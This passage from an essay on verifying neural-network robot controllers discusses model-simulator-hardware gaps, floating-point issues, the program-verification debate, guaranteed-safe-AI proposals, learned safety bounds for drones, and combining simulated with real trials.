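A tester can check a counterexample by recreating the situation on the robot, as was done with the TurtleBot. If the robot fails as predicted, the counterexample is confirmed regardless of how accurate the model was.

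Testing can't fully confirm that a proof holds for the machine, because the proof covers infinitely many runs and a tester can observe only some of them. Each run without a failure is weak evidence that the machine behaves as the model assumes or still works when it doesn't, but a single crash shows that the guarantee doesn't cover the machine as it stands. So a verifier is more useful for finding faults in a robot than for certifying it, at least when the model is doubtful.

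Checking a counterexample isn't always quick. When tests that had failed in simulation were run on a track, three of the eight runs were safe, so a tester who tried each test only once might have missed a real fault. If the machine doesn't fail, either the fault isn't there or the tester didn't recreate the situation closely enough. Some counterexamples come from errors in the model or the simulator and can't be reproduced on the machine.

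### Gaps that open before any hardware

A verified controller can depart from its model even in simulation. Prebet and colleagues, whose highway proof covers trips of any length, worked from a written specification, but the network they wanted to verify came from a simulator that was supposed to match it. In the specification, the "brake" action slows the car, but in the simulator it lowered a target speed by 5, and another program then moved the car's speed towards that target. A car moving at 10 with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by speeding up towards 15.

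They changed this setting and trained a new network. According to Prebet and colleagues' conference slides, the new network had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs. By the formula for clean runs, that puts the crash rate in such traffic below 0.3%. A verifier then took 3.6 hours to find 14,917 regions of inputs where the network's action was unsafe. Simulated runs that started in those regions produced 538 crashes, all of which the car could have avoided by braking.

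The two results are compatible because the 1,000 runs sampled mild traffic. The simulator controls the other cars with a model developed to study congestion, so the car ahead rarely brakes hard. Prebet and colleagues also suspect that the simulator starts cars from only a small part of the possible range. When they made the car ahead brake hard and gave the network's car only the weakest brakes the specification allows, the network's car crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs.

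A monitor derived from the proof prevented all the crashes in this harder test by replacing any action the proof didn't cover. One version of the monitor is also designed to check whether the surroundings behave as the model predicts, and to step in only if they do. Prebet and colleagues had to relax that check because the simulator departed from the model so often that the check would have switched off the protection in most situations. An engineer would face the same choice on a real road and would be less certain which departures are harmless.

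A smaller network, trained with more hard braking in the traffic, had no crashes in 1,000 runs of the harder test, but the verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions. In 221 of the crashes simulated from those regions, the car would have crashed even with full braking, which the proof rules out. This happened because the simulator moves the cars in discrete time steps. With steps a tenth as long, full braking no longer led to a crash, but the network still crashed in almost all of these cases. So the verifier had found real faults, along with a few that existed only in the simulator.

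Prebet and colleagues treated the specification as correct and the simulator as wrong throughout, though they acknowledge that this isn't always justified. In this case a document settled the question, but many projects don't have one.

A second gap lies between the network in the proof and the network on the chip. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give a small example. SoftSign is an S-shaped function that some networks use in their neurons:

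SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

In exact arithmetic, the softsign function, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003. A proof that relies on the function never decreasing therefore doesn't hold for the program. Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different chips. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which such differences were large enough to invalidate many proofs about networks.

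The obvious remedy is to verify the program instead of the formula, but the tools aren't yet reliable enough. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of network code, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11%, a wrong verdict on 3%, and no verdict on the rest, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong.

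Rounding is probably the least important gap for the robots in these cases. An error in the seventh decimal place of a steering command is tiny next to a laser reading that is off by 4 metres, and none of the seven main failures was traced to rounding. It could matter when a network picks the action with the highest score and two scores are nearly equal, or when someone searches for inputs where the rounding goes wrong.

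### The dispute over program proofs

Philosophers and computer scientists argued about this problem long before anyone verified a neural network. Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) opened *The Limits of Correctness* with an incident from October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon, which its designers hadn't allowed for, much as the race car's model had no shiny surfaces. Smith argued that a correctness proof only shows that a program agrees with its specification, and that both rest on a model of the world. Every model leaves things out, but the computer acts on the world itself. He thought there was no theory of how models relate to the world that could close this gap.

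In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), James Fetzer distinguished an algorithm, which is a mathematical object, from a program running on a physical machine. We can prove things about the algorithm, but conclusions about the running program also need premises about the chip and the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions), and the evidence for those premises comes from experience. He concluded that a proof can never completely guarantee how a running program will behave.

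Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson and David Gries, replied angrily, accusing Fetzer of misrepresenting the practice and goals of verification and criticising the journal for publishing him. John Dobson and Brian Randell (1989), in *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality*, focused more on the difference between what specialists understood about their proofs and what outsiders thought the proofs guaranteed. The logician Jon Barwise (1989) pointed out in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that the same problem arises whenever people apply mathematics, because they reason about a model and then have to judge how well it fits the thing they care about.

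Barwise seems right, and his point suggests why the two sides didn't address each other's arguments. Fetzer's logic is sound, but it leaves open how large the remaining risk is. A processor carries out its instructions correctly almost every time, so for a sorting program P(outside) is tiny, and a proof is very strong evidence about what the running program will do. Fetzer's objection therefore has little practical importance for such a program. The race car's proof also has premises about lasers, walls and tyres, and at least one of them failed in over a third of the proved controllers' runs in the unmodified hallway, so his objection is the main practical problem for the car.

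### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, takes the dependence on a model as its starting point. It describes a family of approaches to making advanced AI safe in general, with robots as one application. Each approach has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model or a bound on the probability that it does. Sanjit Seshia, who worked on the test-track study, is a co-author.

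The proposal therefore makes the world model an explicit premise that other people can inspect and criticise, rather than claiming that a proof covers the world directly. It also ranks world models by how much trust they deserve, from no model at all up to models proven to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Because a world model may include uncertainty about its own accuracy, it only has to allow for everything that might happen, not predict exactly what will.

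In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that formal verification can work for the threats that matter most. He argues that nobody should expect strong guarantees about AI in the physical world, and that the best one could hope for is guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. Even a good model would need detailed, current data about the place where the AI operates, and those data are hard to collect.

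The robot cases mostly support Dickson's point about the difficulty. The race car's model left out the property of the walls that mattered, even for a seven-second drive in a measured hallway. The later proof that included missing laser rays took nearly three years of processor time. If a world model allows everything that might happen, a controller that must be safe in all those cases may hardly be able to move.

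But the cases also support the proposal's requirement for a written model. Ivanov and colleagues could identify the failed premise because their model specified what each laser ray should return. Without an explicit model, it is much harder to work out from a crash what to correct. Dickson's objections are also weaker for a narrow task in a controlled place, such as a robot arm behind a fence, because a guarantee there requires far less of the world model than a guarantee about AI in society at large.

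### Guarantees that include measured error

One way to make a proof count for more is to measure how wrong the model is and prove safety for errors of that size. Nubert and colleagues did this for their robot arm with a fixed bound that they measured beforehand. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, update the bound during flight. They model a drone as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x) · u + d(x)

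where f and g are the known physics, u is the command, and d is everything the known physics leaves out, such as wind. A neural network learns to estimate d from recent flight data. The system then compares the network's estimates with what the drone actually did over about the last second, and finds a bound D that should exceed the current error with a chosen probability. This technique is called conformal prediction. A hundred times a second or so, the controller looks for the command closest to the one it wants that would keep the drone safe for any d within D of the estimate.

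In a hardware test of the method, a 38-gram Crazyflie flew a figure-eight between two obstacles while three fans blew at it at 7.6 metres per second. It had to stay at least 1 metre from the centre of each obstacle, and the chosen probability was 90%. The table gives averages over five flights.

| Method | Share of time too close | Average distance beyond the limit (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound, no learning | 0.06% | 0.27 |
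| Two earlier adaptive methods | about 53% | 0.06 |
| New method, learning in flight (two versions) | 0.38% and 1.43% | 0.16 and 0.18 |
| New method, trained beforehand (two versions) | 0.41% and 1.38% | 0.14 and 0.12 |

The new method let the drone fly closer to the obstacles than the worst-case method, and it was far safer than the earlier adaptive ones. But every version broke the limit. In the worst version, which began learning after only about four seconds of data, the drone's closest approach was on average about 12 centimetres inside the limit.

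These violations are consistent with the guarantee, because a 90% bound on d can be wrong 10% of the time, or for about ten of the hundred commands sent each second. The abstract's claim that the approach guarantees safety "at all time" is therefore too strong for these flights. The flights in wind also used an approximate version of the bound, which estimates the true d from differences between successive noisy measurements. Pan and colleagues prove a theorem that gives a stronger guarantee without this approximation, but it requires a limit on how quickly the unknown d can change. In simulations with one obstacle, the learning controller stayed about seven or eight times further from it with the theorem's bound than with the approximate one.

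The simulations in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues, 2026) show that a safety filter with a certificate for the wrong model can be worse than no filter. A simulated car with realistic tyres raced past obstacles on 200 tracks, first with a planning program alone and then with a filter that corrected the planner's commands. The filter's certificate was for a simpler car with no tyre slip. Adding the filter raised the number of tracks on which the car was unsafe from 1 to 58 at 3.5 metres per second, and from 12 to 70 at 4 metres per second, because it overrode a planner that had been doing fairly well. The paper reports no hardware tests and leaves transfer to hardware as an open problem.

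Vamsi and colleagues' own filter learns the car's behaviour from data, and with it the planner was safe on all 200 tracks at both speeds. They also prove a bound on how far errors in the learned models can shift a command. Some errors in the bound are divided by σ⁴, where σ measures how strongly the command can still affect safety, so halving σ makes those terms sixteen times larger. At 6 metres per second, the front tyres reach their limit, steering loses its effect, and σ falls sharply. The filter then steered the car into the wall. The result is useful even without hardware tests because it indicates where the guarantee will stop holding before a real car reaches that point. However, the bound applies to a simplified version of the filter, and they don't claim that its exact constants hold for the version they raced.

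### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Statistics can also make simulated evidence count for more, without a proof. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. They run n tests both on the robot and in simulation, and N more in simulation only. The estimate of the robot's average score is

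average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the n pairs

Suppose a robot scores 90% in 1,000 simulated tests. In 60 paired tests, it scores 85% in simulation and 70% in reality. The simulator overestimated success by 15 points in the paired tests, so the estimated real success rate is 90% − 15% = 75%. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid however bad the simulator is, though a worse simulator makes the interval wider.

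The extra simulations help only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores themselves. When both kinds of score vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5. The results fit this rule when Badithela and colleagues tested two learned policies on a Franka robot arm that picked up toy kitchen objects, with 60 paired trials for each evaluation. With a correlation of 0.72, the method needed just over 25% fewer real trials to get an equally narrow interval, and with 0.59 it needed just over 20% fewer. In a third evaluation the correlation was about −0.05, and the simulations didn't help. With a correlation of 0.59, the interval stopped shrinking after about 500 extra simulated tests, so running more simulations couldn't make up for the imperfect correlation.

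A saving of a quarter is useful but modest, and the method is better for estimating average performance than the rate of rare accidents. Its 90% interval for the first policy was still 16 percentage points wide, far too wide to show that a car crashes in fewer than 1% of its runs. The real tests must also be a random sample of the simulated ones, so the hand-picked tests at the track wouldn't qualify, although they were much better than random ones for finding failures.

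When a controller has a proof, engineers can learn more from each real run by recording whether it stayed within the model as well as whether it crashed. Waite and colleagues' annotated recordings of the race car already show this for the laser, since any run with a wall missing from its scan was outside the model, even if it ended safely.
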